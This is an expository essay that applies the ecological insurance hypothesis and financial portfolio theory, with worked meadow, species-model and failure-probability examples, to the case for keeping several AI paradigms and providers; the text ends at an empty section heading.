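# The ecological insurance hypothesis and portfolio effects as arguments for technological diversity

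## The argument from diversity and its premises

The ecological insurance hypothesis is the claim that having more species protects an ecosystem's functioning, because some species keep working when others fail. A similar idea in finance, the portfolio effect, is that the total value of an investment varies less when it is spread over parts that do not all move together. Ecologists adopted this idea and still use it. *Managing ecosystems under climate change using nature's hidden design* (Vanos, 2026) describes portfolio effects at every level from habitats and populations to whole energy pathways. Some writers now apply the same thinking to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that a society that depends on one kind of AI is like a region that grows one crop, and that it would do better to maintain several kinds, partly for the sake of people not yet born.

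### A meadow with two grasses

An ecosystem function is a process that keeps an ecosystem running, such as photosynthesis or decomposition. Ecologists often track it through one quantity, such as the plant matter a field produces in a year. Species richness is the number of species present. In *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance*, Bouvier, Venail and colleagues (2012) state the insurance hypothesis as the prediction that richness improves functioning in a variable environment. The environment has to be variable because in a constant one there would be nothing to insure against.

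Suppose a farmer sows a meadow with one grass, and wet and dry years are equally common. The grass yields 3 tonnes of hay per hectare in a wet year and 1 tonne in a dry year, so the average is 2 tonnes. Variance measures how far the yields spread around that average, and is the mean of their squared differences from it. Each year's yield differs from the average by 1 tonne, so the variance is 1.

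Now the farmer plants half the meadow with a second grass, which also yields 3 tonnes in its good years and 1 in its bad ones. The effect on the harvest depends on whether its good years coincide with those of the first grass. Correlation (ρ) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Second grass | Correlation (ρ) | Hay per hectare | Average | Variance | Years with only 1 tonne |
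|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 or 1 | 2 | 1 | half |
| Thrives in the same years as the first | 1 | 3 or 1 | 2 | 1 | half |
| Has good years unrelated to the first | 0 | 3, 2 or 1 | 2 | 0.5 | a quarter |
| Thrives in the opposite years | −1 | always 2 | 2 | 0 | none |

Adding a second species that thrives in the same years as the first doubles the richness but provides no insurance. The benefit comes from asynchrony, the degree to which species rise and fall at different times. Asynchrony usually comes from response diversity, which is variation in how species that do the same job react to the same disturbance. A formula from portfolio theory extends the table to any number of parts and any correlation between them.

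### What "diversity helps" can mean

People who claim that diversity helps often mean that it makes performance steadier. In the meadow, this is the fall in variance from 1 to 0.5 or to 0.

The claim that diversity raises the average yield is separate from the claim that it makes yields steadier. Sowing two grasses in fixed halves doesn't raise the average, which is 2 tonnes in every row of the table. The average rises only if the grass that suits the year can spread into the other's ground. If the wet-year grass covered the whole meadow in wet years, and the dry-year grass covered it in dry years, the meadow would yield 3 tonnes every year. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau's 1999 model, which gave the insurance hypothesis its mathematical form, includes both steadier yields and a higher average.

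The apparent size of a gain in average output also depends on what it is compared with. *Effects of Algal Diversity on the Production of Biomass* notes that biomass tends to rise with the number of species, but that diverse communities seldom produce more than the most productive species does alone. The experimenters grew freshwater algae in uniform and varied nutrient conditions to test whether the number of species would matter more in varied conditions, but it had the same effect in both. A farmer who already knows the best species therefore gets little extra output from a mixture, though the case for mixing is much stronger if the farmer does not know which species is best.

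Most people who buy insurance want a lower chance of total failure. If 1 tonne of hay is too little to feed the herd, the last column of the table gives the chance of a ruinous year. Low variance does not guarantee that this chance is low. Suppose that a fire destroys the whole meadow once in fifty years. Two grasses with opposite good years would give a perfectly even harvest for decades, but the chance of losing everything in a given year would still be one in fifty, the same as with one grass. The fire is a common cause, a single event or shared feature that makes several parts fail together. A long run of steady harvests is no evidence against such a cause. This matters for AI because much of the worry concerns rare and very large failures.

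### Providers and paradigms

A provider is an organisation that builds AI models or offers them for use. A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come from three providers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) but belong to one paradigm. All three are large language models built with deep learning, which means training many-layered artificial neural networks on very large amounts of data.

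Other paradigms exist. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) gives what it calls a "cartoon view" of the field's history, in which one approach represents knowledge explicitly in symbols and rules, another uses neural networks that learn from scratch, and a third is based on the view that intelligence needs a body acting in a physical environment.

Four companies that all use deep learning represent one paradigm, just as four merchants who sell the same variety of wheat supply one crop. A farmer who buys from all four is protected if one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or delivers a bad batch, but a fungus that attacks the variety will still destroy the wheat in every field. Likewise, a hospital with contracts at four such AI companies can cope with an outage or a training mistake at one of them, but has no protection against a weakness inherent in deep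 learning. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, observe that virtually all the competing companies build "on a common base of existing research results and computing technology".

Several paradigms can also share one supplier. A rule-based program and a neural network that run in the same data centre will both fail in a power cut there. Variety of providers and variety of paradigms protect against different failures, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

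The boundaries between paradigms are also blurry. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with older tree-search methods. Jensen and colleagues list six candidates for the next paradigm and acknowledge that they overlap. The six include neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, and multi-agent AI, in which many specialised programs work together. A multi-agent system may consist of one language model used in several roles, in which case the number of agents is a poor guide to its safety. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agreement among such agents can be mistaken for reliability, and that real diversity requires different underlying models, training methods and ways of reasoning.

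### From ecosystems to AI

Researchers on resilience, the capacity of a system to keep functioning through shocks, extended the argument from ecology to society. Walker, Crépin and colleagues open *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy* with the example of the Ever Given, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021. They argue that societies can no longer take response diversity for granted and must design it deliberately. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Diversity is essential for resilience to thrive* compares diversity to an insurance policy against getting stuck in a single, vulnerable way of doing things.

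In AI, the reasoning has come mostly from people who think the field has grown too narrow. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) measured that narrowing in research papers in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They define technological diversity as the degree to which different technologies for similar purposes coexist. They want it for resilience, so that users have something to switch to when the dominant design turns out to be flawed, for inclusion, because one design may not suit every sector or community, and for creativity, because inventors recombine old ideas. Only resilience belongs to the insurance argument, since inclusion and creativity would be reasons for variety even if nothing unexpected ever happened.

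The philosopher and data scientist David Danks argued for diversity in AI in a March 2023 talk, "Letting a Thousand AI's Bloom", summarised by the Computing Community Consortium, a US association of computing researchers. He described a spectrum from Thomas Kuhn's picture of science, in which most researchers work within one dominant framework, to Paul Feyerabend's, in which they pursue every idea, even astrology. Danks wanted neither extreme and thought AI was sliding towards uniformity. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) likened AI research to farming a single crop, which can be very productive at the expense of biodiversity.

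Some newer work argues for variety among models or agents, which can exist entirely within deep learning. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends groups of differing AI agents that "hedge against error through diversity". *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites ecosystems and banking as precedents and uses a measure from biology to calculate the effective number of distinct models in an AI ecosystem.

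### The argument step by step

Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows what conditions AI systems will face, or which of their weaknesses will come to light.
2. Different technologies respond differently to the same change in conditions.
3. A society with a mixture of technologies therefore loses less when conditions change than a society that relies on one.
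4. The loss avoided is greater than the cost of keeping the mixture.
5. So the present generation should keep several technologies alive and pass them on.

Uncertainty is the easiest premise to grant, and the history of AI supports it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could pick several. Cognitive science ranked first at 47.9 per cent, neural networks ranked fourth at 39.6 per cent, and 32.5 per cent of respondents chose methods "currently completely unknown", although deep learning was already on its way to dominating the field. Jensen and colleagues add that governments paid for decades of neural-network research as part of a "diversified portfolio of alternative paradigms", without foreseeing which would succeed. However, this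 is a single success identified in hindsight, and the account omits the cost of the approaches that failed.

Uncertainty is also a sounder basis for the argument than any list of things deep learning cannot do. In 2023 Danks told the science writer Bennie Mols that deep learning was bad at symbolic reasoning and planning, but deep-learning systems have since become far better at both. Whether the dominant paradigm works is now less uncertain than what flaws may come to light once much of society depends on it.

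The analogy with ecology is most open to challenge in its claim that technologies respond differently. Walker and colleagues report that some minor rangeland grasses serve the same function as the dominant ones and can replace them after drought or heavy grazing. They also describe "false response diversity" in small-scale fisheries, where families add a second income by selling and repairing fishing gear but lose both incomes when the fish disappear. Whether AI systems resemble the grasses or the fishing families is an empirical question. The relevant evidence is how much data, methods and hardware their builders share, and how often models from different companies give the same wrong answer.

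Even when systems respond differently, a mixture reduces losses only for some kinds of harm. Each additional independent system helps if society is safe as long as one still works, but it adds another chance of disaster if one badly behaved system is enough to cause it (a weakest-link harm). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses comparisons with mixed seed and mixed investments to explain why many differing AI agents are likely. It then treats that variation as a condition for natural selection among AIs, which it describes as dangerous. Diversity can also protect something harmful. *The portfolio effect cushions mosquito populations and malaria transmission* concerns mosquitoes that withstand control programmes because of their variety, and Walker and colleagues say that response diversity is neither good nor bad in itself. Studies of fisheries, grasslands and animal communities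 test how well mixtures hold up in nature, but for AI the premise that a mixture reduces losses has to be checked separately for each kind of harm.

The cost premise is easy to overlook in the meadow example because the second grass is as productive as the first. Suppose the second grass yields 0.5 tonnes in wet years and 2.5 in dry ones. The half-and-half meadow then yields 1.75 tonnes every year, while the first grass alone would average 2. The difference of 0.25 tonnes is the insurance premium. A farmer whose animals starve below 1.5 tonnes should accept that loss, but one with a large barn can avoid it by storing the surplus from wet years. In general, let *p* be the chance that the dominant technology fails in a way the alternative would survive, *L* the loss the alternative would prevent, and *c* the cost of keeping the alternative. Judged by average losses alone, the premise holds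 when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Nobody has a good figure for *p*, because of the same uncertainty that motivated the argument. Walker and colleagues concede that the benefits of such investments are very hard to assess. The drawbacks are easier to see. Danks accepted that a uniform field makes faster short-term progress and that a varied one wastes more on theories that fail. Gill (2023), in *CCC at AAAS Panel Recap*, reports that in the discussion after the talk Danks also said deep learning had for some time delivered improvements more cheaply than other kinds of AI, though this was beginning to change. Better evidence would come from the cost of maintaining a neglected technology and the reasons markets drop one.

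The conclusion also needs the moral premise that people living now owe later generations some freedom of choice. Klinger and colleagues touch on this when they suggest that, if technologies embody political values, keeping several could serve "inter-generational solidarity". Economists would call this option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. But the cost falls on people living now, and Walker and colleagues ask who should pay it. How much people now should spend depends partly on how quickly the skills and equipment behind an unused technology decay, and on whether later generations could rebuild it themselves.

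## How species diversity steadies an ecosystem

The insurance hypothesis grew out of a dispute about whether diversity steadies an ecosystem. Before the 1970s, most ecologists thought it did. McCann (2000), reviewing the dispute, traces this belief to field observations by Eugene Odum and Charles Elton. Invading species took hold most often on farmland, where people had left only a few species. Plagues of plant-eating insects were common in northern forests but unheard of in the more diverse forests of the tropics.

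In *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, Robert MacArthur (1955) tried to quantify this. He called a community stable if an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the others. A predator with many kinds of prey can eat something else when one kind runs short, which protects both the predator and the scarce prey. MacArthur therefore counted the routes energy can take up a food web. If *p* is the share of energy that follows a given route, his measure of stability is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all routes. A single food chain scores 0, and four equally used routes score log 4, or about 1.4. The score rises with the number of feeding links. It also rises with the number of species if each keeps the same number of prey.

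MacArthur first required that stability increase with the number of links, then chose a formula that met this requirement, so the formula was not yet evidence that diversity stabilises anything.

In 1973 Robert May tested the belief mathematically and got the opposite result. He built model communities at random, drawing by chance which species affected one another and how strongly, and asked whether each community would return to balance after a small push. As Jacquet et al. (2016) set out, May concluded that such a community could be stable only if

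σ√(SC) < d

Here S is the number of species, C is the probability that any two of them interact, σ is the standard deviation of their interaction strengths, and d is how strongly each species limits its own growth. If σ = 0.4, C = 0.25 and d = 1, the left-hand side is 0.89 with 20 species, and the community can be stable. With 40 species it is 1.26, and the community will almost certainly not return to balance.

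Allesina and Tang (2012) explain the rule geometrically. A community's eigenvalues near its balance point give the rates at which small disturbances grow or die away. In a large random community, they fill a circle centred on −d, with radius σ√(SC). Each added species widens the circle, and once its edge passes zero, some disturbance will grow. The argument is not specific to living things, and May's earlier paper, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), took up a suggestion by Gardner and Ashby about large, randomly connected systems.

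Real food webs are not random, however, and McCann reports that Peter Yodzis found that models based on recorded food webs were generally more stable than May's. So May had shown only that diversity doesn't guarantee stability, not that it prevents stability.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when ecologists distinguished a community's total output from the numbers of each species in it. MacArthur and May asked about single species, whereas a farmer cares about the total hay harvest. In the meadow whose two grasses have opposite good years, each grass swings between 0.5 and 1.5 tonnes on its half of a hectare, but the total is always 2 tonnes. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, point out that experiments have found that diversity can steady the total while making individual species less steady. *Consistently positive effect of species diversity*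 notes that a growing number of experiments have found this steadying effect on the total.

The two camps also measured different things. May asked whether a community recovers from a single small disturbance, while field ecologists usually measure how much output varies from year to year under continual disturbance. The insurance hypothesis is mainly about year-to-year variation, so May's result does not refute it.

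### Yachi and Loreau's model

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, modeled the insurance idea. They assemble many imaginary ecosystems, each with *n* species drawn at random from the same pool. Averaging over the draws separates the effect of the number of species from the effect of which species are drawn.

The model represents environmental changes, such as those in rainfall and temperature, only through their effects on the species. Each species has a productivity between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (its maximum) that varies randomly from one time period to the next. The correlation ρ between two species describes how similarly they respond to environmental changes.

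Yachi and Loreau work out two extreme cases of how the productivity of individual species determines that of the whole ecosystem. In the first, which they call equivalence, the species hardly affect one another, and the ecosystem's productivity is the average of theirs. In the second, which they call dominance, the species that does best in a given period crowds out the rest, and the ecosystem is as productive as that one species. They expected real ecosystems to lie somewhere between the two. They note that in experiments with plants, a mixture of two species often yielded about as much as the better one grown alone.

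Finally, they calculate the mean and variance of each ecosystem's productivity over time, and average the results across all ecosystems with the same number of species. They call it a buffering effect if the variance falls as *n* rises, and a performance-enhancing effect if the mean rises.

In the simplest example, species respond independently, and each is equally likely to have any productivity from 0 to 1. A single species then has a mean productivity of 0.5. For *n* species under dominance, the mean is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is because *n* productivities scattered at random between 0 and 1 divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and *n* of those gaps lie below the highest value. With four species, the expected highest productivity is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The expected average of the four is still 0.5, because high and low productivities offset each other.

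| Number of species | Mean (best species) | Variance (best species) | Chance of output below 0.2 (best species) | Mean (average) | Variance (average) | Chance of output below 0.2 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.056 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.042 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.027 | 0.16% | 0.50 | 0.021 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.007 | 0.00001% | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.03% |

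Both rules reduce the variance, but only dominance raises the mean. The table again shows why variance is a poor guide to the risk of a ruinous year. With four species, the averaging ecosystem varies less than the dominance ecosystem, but its output falls below 0.2 about ten times as often.

### What makes the insurance strong or weak

According to Yachi and Loreau, the strength of both effects depends on how the species combine into a total, how out of step their responses are, and the detailed form of those responses.

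Asynchrony matters most, because a hundred species that fluctuate identically are no steadier than one. Yachi and Loreau analyse the case of dominance, in which the most productive species at any given time sets the productivity of the whole ecosystem. In that case, almost any departure from perfect correlation between species is enough for mean productivity to approach its maximum of 1, and its variance to approach 0, as species are added.

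That last result is too optimistic if a common cause can strike every species at once, and a low correlation measured over ordinary and extraordinary periods together can hide such a cause. If the species in the table also face the meadow's one-in-fifty fire, the correlation between any two of them is still only about 0.06, which most people would regard as negligible, yet no number of species can raise the mean above 0.98.

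How many species are enough depends on the form of their responses. If each species independently produces 1 in half of the periods and 0 in the other half, then under dominance the ecosystem fails only when all *n* species fail together, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Ten species give a mean output of 0.999, and further species add almost nothing. If each species instead always produces exactly 0.5, adding species never helps.

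Yachi and Loreau apply this result to conservation. An ecosystem of 100 all-or-nothing species could lose 90 with only a 0.1% drop in productivity, but losing eight of the remaining ten would reduce productivity by a quarter. A long series of extinctions with little effect is therefore a poor guide to the damage the next few will do. Where species vary little over time, as they may in some tropical ecosystems, Yachi and Loreau expect productivity to decline gradually, roughly in proportion to the number of species lost.

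Under dominance, a species also has to be the most productive one in at least some conditions to provide insurance. If another species always outperforms it, it contributes nothing, and adding more species like it doesn't help. The two species' productivity ranges have to overlap before the weaker one can provide any insurance.

How the species combine has its largest effect on the mean. As with the two grasses, the mean rises only if some process gives more weight to whichever species suits current conditions. Yachi and Loreau argue that even a slight tendency of this kind would raise the mean above the plain average.

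However, Isbell, Cowles and colleagues (2018) explain in *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places* that the mean does not rise if species come to dominate for reasons unrelated to their productivity, and that it can fall if changing conditions let less productive species take over. In the 18-year grassland experiment they analysed, the effect was positive and made up 19 per cent of the total gain from diversity.

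### Adding population growth and competition

Yachi and Loreau represent a species by a series of random numbers, whereas Loreau and de Mazancourt model births, deaths and competition for space. In their equations, a species' growth in each period depends on crowding by its own members and by competitors, and on two kinds of random variation. Environmental variation, such as a dry summer, affects every member of a species alike. Demographic variation comes from chance in individual births and deaths, and it matters most when a population is small.

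Loreau and de Mazancourt begin with a symmetrical community, in which all S species have the same growth rate, carrying capacity and sensitivity to the environment. The species differ only in when their good and bad periods come. To measure how far these periods coincide, they use a quantity φ, the synchrony of environmental responses. It compares the variance of the species' combined response with what the variance would be if all the species moved perfectly in step.

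The formula for φ takes only a few lines. Let σ² be the variance of each species' response and ρ the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the sum contains S terms of size σ², one for each species. It also contains S(S − 1) terms of size ρσ², because each of the S species can be paired with S − 1 others. If the species moved in perfect step, the variance of the sum would be S²σ². Dividing the first amount by the second gives

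φ = [Sσ² + S(S − 1)ρσ²] / S²σ² = [1 + (S − 1)ρ] / S

Portfolio theory has the same expression for money divided equally among S investments. With four species, φ is 0.25 if the responses are independent, 0.625 if their average correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

Synchrony then enters an equation for the variability of the community's total biomass, the combined weight of its living matter:

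CV² = (φσₑ² + σ_d²/N) / [r(2 − r)]

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of total biomass divided by its mean. σₑ² and σ_d² are the variances due to environmental and demographic luck, N is the mean total biomass, and r is the rate at which a species grows without crowding. Suppose r = 1, σₑ = 0.2, and the community is large enough for demographic luck to be negligible. A single species then has a CV of 20 per cent. Having four species reduces it to 10 per cent if their responses are independent, but only to about 16 per cent if the average correlation between their responses is 0.5.

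Loreau and de Mazancourt derived the equation for small fluctuations around an equilibrium. It describes good and bad years in a functioning ecosystem but does not estimate the chance that the whole system collapses.

### Why competition does not steady the total

The strength of competition enters the equation for CV only through its effect on N. Many ecologists had assumed that competition itself provides insurance, because when one species declines, its competitors take over the space, which should keep the total level.

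In the symmetrical community, competition often does make species fluctuate in opposite directions. It also makes each of them fluctuate more widely, and the two effects cancel exactly in the total. What remains is the effect on biomass. If K is the biomass that one species could sustain alone and β is the strength of competition between species (0 for none, 1 for as much as a species exerts on itself), then

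N = SK / [1 + (S − 1)β]

With four species and K = 100, total biomass is 400 without competition and 160 when β is 0.5. Chance births and deaths have a larger relative effect on the smaller total, so competition makes the total slightly less steady.

Loreau and de Mazancourt illustrate this with a simulation of two species that differ somewhat in growth rate and capacity. Without competition, the correlation between their biomasses was 0.02 and the CV of their total biomass was 0.028. With strong competition, the correlation fell to −0.74, but the CV rose to 0.043. A researcher who saw only the negative correlation would have wrongly concluded that the second mixture provided better insurance. Because competition also affects how the species' numbers move, researchers need to know how each species responds to the environment to tell whether a mixture provides insurance.

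Without the symmetry assumption, species can respond to disturbance at different speeds, which may also steady the total. In the equation, r(2 − r) is largest when r = 1. Populations that grow much more slowly take a long time to recover, and those with r close to 2 overshoot and swing back. In simulations that paired a very slow species with faster ones, competition could restrain the fast species and steady the total, much as the older intuition had suggested. But a mixture of fast and slow species was seldom steadier than a community in which every species responded at the intermediate speed. When Loreau and de Mazancourt let every characteristic vary in simulated communities of 2 to 32 species, competition was more likely to unsettle the total when it was stronger and when there were more species.

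The remaining mechanism is weaker competition. If one plant draws water from deep in the soil and another from near the surface, they compete less and their total biomass is higher, which makes chance births and deaths less important. Loreau (2019) reports signs of this mechanism in all four grassland experiments analysed, and signs of asynchronous responses in only one. This seems to count against the insurance hypothesis, but Loreau and de Mazancourt argue that most experiments have been too short to reveal asynchrony, which takes a long series of good and bad years to detect. They also expect the biomass effect to be strongest in small plots, which experimenters usually use. Over a large area, N is so big that the demographic term almost vanishes, and asynchrony would have to provide most of the stabilising effect.

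### Species that do the same job but fail differently

Suppose five species of bee pollinate an orchard, and any one of them could do the job alone if it were numerous enough. Ecologists call this functional redundancy. If a disease wipes out one species, the other four can take over. But if all five nest in the same hedgerow and the farmer removes it, the orchard loses all its pollinators.

In 2003, Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues drew attention to this difference, which they called response diversity. It requires species that do the same job but react differently. An earthworm may respond to a drought very differently from a bee, but it cannot pollinate the trees, while two bee species with identical needs can both pollinate but will disappear together. McCann likewise describes the insurance hypothesis as combining two ideas: a richer community is more likely to contain species that can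 replace one another, and more likely to contain some that respond differently to a disturbance.

On this account, the number of species is only a rough indicator of stability, because adding species just raises the odds that the right combination is present. Mori et al. (2013) warn that species richness may not capture the aspects of diversity most relevant to stability, and *Combining field experiments and predictive models* treats response diversity as a precondition for insurance effects.

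Response diversity is harder to observe than richness. Researchers can count the bee species in an area, but to learn how each would respond to a new pesticide, they must run an experiment or observe the harm after exposure. Mori and colleagues described response diversity as poorly understood. The requirement that species do the same job also conflicts somewhat with the requirement that they respond differently, because species that do the same job often do it in similar ways, and species with similar bodies and habits tend to have similar weaknesses.

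### What would play each part among AI systems

The model's insurance effects depend on conditions that AI systems may or may not meet. One is that disturbances recur and none is final. Yachi and Loreau average productivity over many periods, and a species that produces nothing in one period remains available in the next. Among AI systems, the closest parallels are everyday problems such as outages, faulty updates and changes in what users ask for. A firm that loses one of its providers for an afternoon has it back the next day. Over hundreds of such incidents, using a mixture of providers should make the firm's work steadier. But if a failure ends in disaster, no good periods follow to offset it.

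Insurance also requires survivors that can expand. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* describes the hypothesis as otherwise redundant species increasing in number to make up for the decline of the dominant one. An AI provider would need spare computing capacity to expand, and its new customers would need software and staff able to work with a different model. If every data centre is already full, the providers that survive a large failure can serve only their existing users, however different their technology is.

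The replacement must also be able to do the job. An earthworm cannot pollinate an orchard that has lost its bees. Likewise, a rule-based program that checks tax returns could not take over from a language model that drafts letters and writes code, even if it were immune to every weakness of deep learning. An alternative paradigm that cannot yet do what deep learning does provides no insurance for those tasks today. The case for keeping it has to rest on its option value, meaning the value of what it might become.

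Diversity can raise average performance as well as steady it only if something shifts work towards whichever system is best under current conditions. In a meadow, competition does this without anyone knowing which grass is best. Among AI systems, customers choose the system, or software sends each request to one of several models. Either can react to an outage within minutes because everyone can see it. But a model that gives plausible but wrong answers may keep its users for a long time, and buyers may choose by price or habit anyway. Dominance then depends only weakly on performance, and Isbell and colleagues expect no gain in the mean, or even a loss, in that situation. If each hospital stays with its own supplier, the health service as a whole is close to Yachi and Loreau's averaging case. Mistakes that different suppliers make at different times will partly cancel out in the total, but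 the average quality of the answers will not improve.

Market shares could mislead in much the same way as the biomasses in Loreau and de Mazancourt's simulation. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so when one provider gains, others must lose. Two providers' shares can therefore move in opposite directions for years even if their models have identical weaknesses. Evidence of insurance would have to come from how the models respond to the same disturbance, such as a new kind of attack or an unfamiliar type of question.

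Competition raises a further difficulty because it can eliminate the weaker performers as well as favour the best one. In Yachi and Loreau's model, a species that does badly one year is still there the next and can take over if conditions change. But an AI company that goes two years without customers may have dismissed its engineers and sold its computers by the time anyone needs it.

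## What a portfolio can and cannot protect against

An investor who divides money among several companies' shares has the same problem as the farmer with two grasses, though usually with more holdings and less extreme correlations between them. Harry Markowitz formulated the problem mathematically in 1952. His theory links the risk of each asset, meaning anything held for its return, to the risk of the whole portfolio. Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues (2014) apply the theory to fish in *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, treating each salmon population as an asset. They stress that a portfolio's risk can differ greatly from the risks of its assets.

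Suppose there are *n* assets, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The investor puts 1/*n* of the money into each. As in the ecologists' synchrony index φ, the variance of the sum has *n* terms of size σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size ρσ². Holding only 1/*n* of each asset divides them all by *n*². The variance of the portfolio is therefore

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n* = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

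The bracketed term on the right is φ, rearranged. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut and Connolly, 2013) also writes φ in this form, and cautions that it holds only when all species have the same variance.

With σ² set to 1, the formula gives these variances:

| Correlation (ρ) | 4 assets | 100 assets | Limit as assets are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
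| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A portfolio of four independent assets is slightly steadier than one of a hundred assets with a correlation of 0.25 between them. If the correlation is 0.75, increasing the number of assets from four to a hundred makes the portfolio only slightly steadier.

### Why the variance stops falling

The portfolio's variance cannot fall below ρσ², however many assets the investor buys. Each asset's return can be treated as the sum of a part shared by all the assets, with variance ρσ², and a separate part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², so that any two assets have correlation ρ. Averaging *n* assets divides the variance of the separate parts by *n*, because their ups and downs partly cancel, but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

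In 1964 William Sharpe distinguished two kinds of risk. Diversification reduces specific (or unsystematic) risk, which affects some assets and not others, but it does not reduce systematic risk, which affects all of them. Griffiths and colleagues give large shifts in ocean climate as an example of systematic risk for salmon. A landslide that blocks one river would be a specific risk.

Whether a risk is systematic depends on what is in the portfolio. A weakness inherent in deep learning is systematic for the hospital with four deep-learning suppliers, but it would be specific to part of the portfolio if the hospital could also do the work with a rule-based program.

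### How many independent assets a mixture is worth

The effective number is the number of fully independent systems that would give the same protection as the correlated ones actually held. Since *m* independent assets have a portfolio variance of σ²/*m*, setting this equal to σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n* gives

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

When the correlation between assets is 0.25, four assets reduce variance as much as 2.3 independent ones would, and a hundred reduce it as much as 3.9 would. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so no number of these assets can do better than 4 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.75, the limit is 1.33.

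Negative correlations raise the effective number above the actual one, but they are hard to find in large groups. If one grass does well exactly when another does badly, a third grass cannot be the opposite of both. Thibaut and Connolly give the lowest possible average correlation among *n* species as −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1/3 for four species and about −0.01 for a hundred.

The formula also assumes equal shares. If the assets are independent and equally variable, the effective number of assets is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose one AI provider handles 70 per cent of a country's work and three others handle 10 per cent each. The squares add up to 0.52, so the four providers give only as much protection as 1.9 equal ones would, even if they have no weakness in common.

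Assets also differ in variance. If a steady asset has a variance of 1 and an independent, erratic one has a variance of 4, an even split has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the steady asset alone. Putting only 20 per cent in the erratic asset and the rest in the steady one gives a variance of 0.8. A less dependable technology can thus make a mixture steadier if its share is small.

### Statistical averaging in ecology

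In 1998 two groups of ecologists, led by Daniel Doak and David Tilman, brought this reasoning into the study of ecosystems. Thibaut and Connolly credit Tilman's group with the first use of "portfolio effect" for the link between diversity and stability. Doak's group concentrated on statistical averaging. If several species fluctuate at random and their fluctuations are not perfectly correlated, their total abundance fluctuates proportionately less than the abundance of each species does. This effect doesn't require the species to interact. Doak's group also found that it is stronger when species are about equally abundant, for the same reason that the four unequal AI providers count as fewer than two.

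When an investor halves a shareholding, its gains and losses also halve, so its variability relative to its size stays the same. But a population that shrinks by half may become more variable relative to its size. Ecologists describe this with a power law in which a population's variance is proportional to its mean raised to some power *b*, which equals 2 for a financial holding.

Tilman's group predicted a stronger stabilising effect at higher values of *b*. Thibaut and Connolly's equations imply that dividing a fixed total abundance equally among *n* independent species multiplies the squared coefficient of variation by *n*^(1 − *b*). Four species reduce it to a quarter if *b* is 2 and to a half if *b* is 1.5. If *b* is 1, there is no gain, because the extra instability of the smaller populations cancels the benefit of averaging. Thibaut and Connolly add that some experiments have contradicted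 the predicted effect of *b*.

The same question arises when a market splits among more companies. A provider with a quarter of the customers may have fewer engineers to find faults and less money to survive a bad year. The portfolio formula would then overstate the benefit of the split.

### When systems either work or fail

For systems that either work or fail, the chance that all of them fail at once needs a calculation of its own.

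Suppose each of four AI systems has a 0.1 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Now suppose that a common cause with a yearly probability of 0.05 brings down all four, while each system's total chance of failing stays at 0.1. Let *q* be the chance that a system fails independently in a year without the common cause. Then 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.1, so *q* is about 0.053. The chance that all four fail is now 0.05 + 0.95*q*⁴, or 0.050007, which is about 500 times as high as without the common cause.

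| Systems held | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause of probability 0.01 | All fail, with a common cause of probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

With the larger common cause, a second system nearly halves the risk, but a third and fourth reduce it very little further. Someone who already has two systems would reduce the risk far more by making the common cause rarer than by buying a third system.

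As with the fire in the meadow, a low correlation can hide the risk of total failure. With the smaller common cause, the correlation between any two systems' failures is only 0.09, yet total failure is about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. The effective number of systems also depends on the kind of protection being measured. By the variance formula, these four systems are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones. By the chance of total failure, they are equivalent to 2, because two independent systems would both fail with a probability of 0.01.

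A record in which such a cause never appears would not rule it out either, because a cause with a yearly probability of 0.01 has about a 90 per cent chance of not occurring in any given decade.

### Correlations can rise

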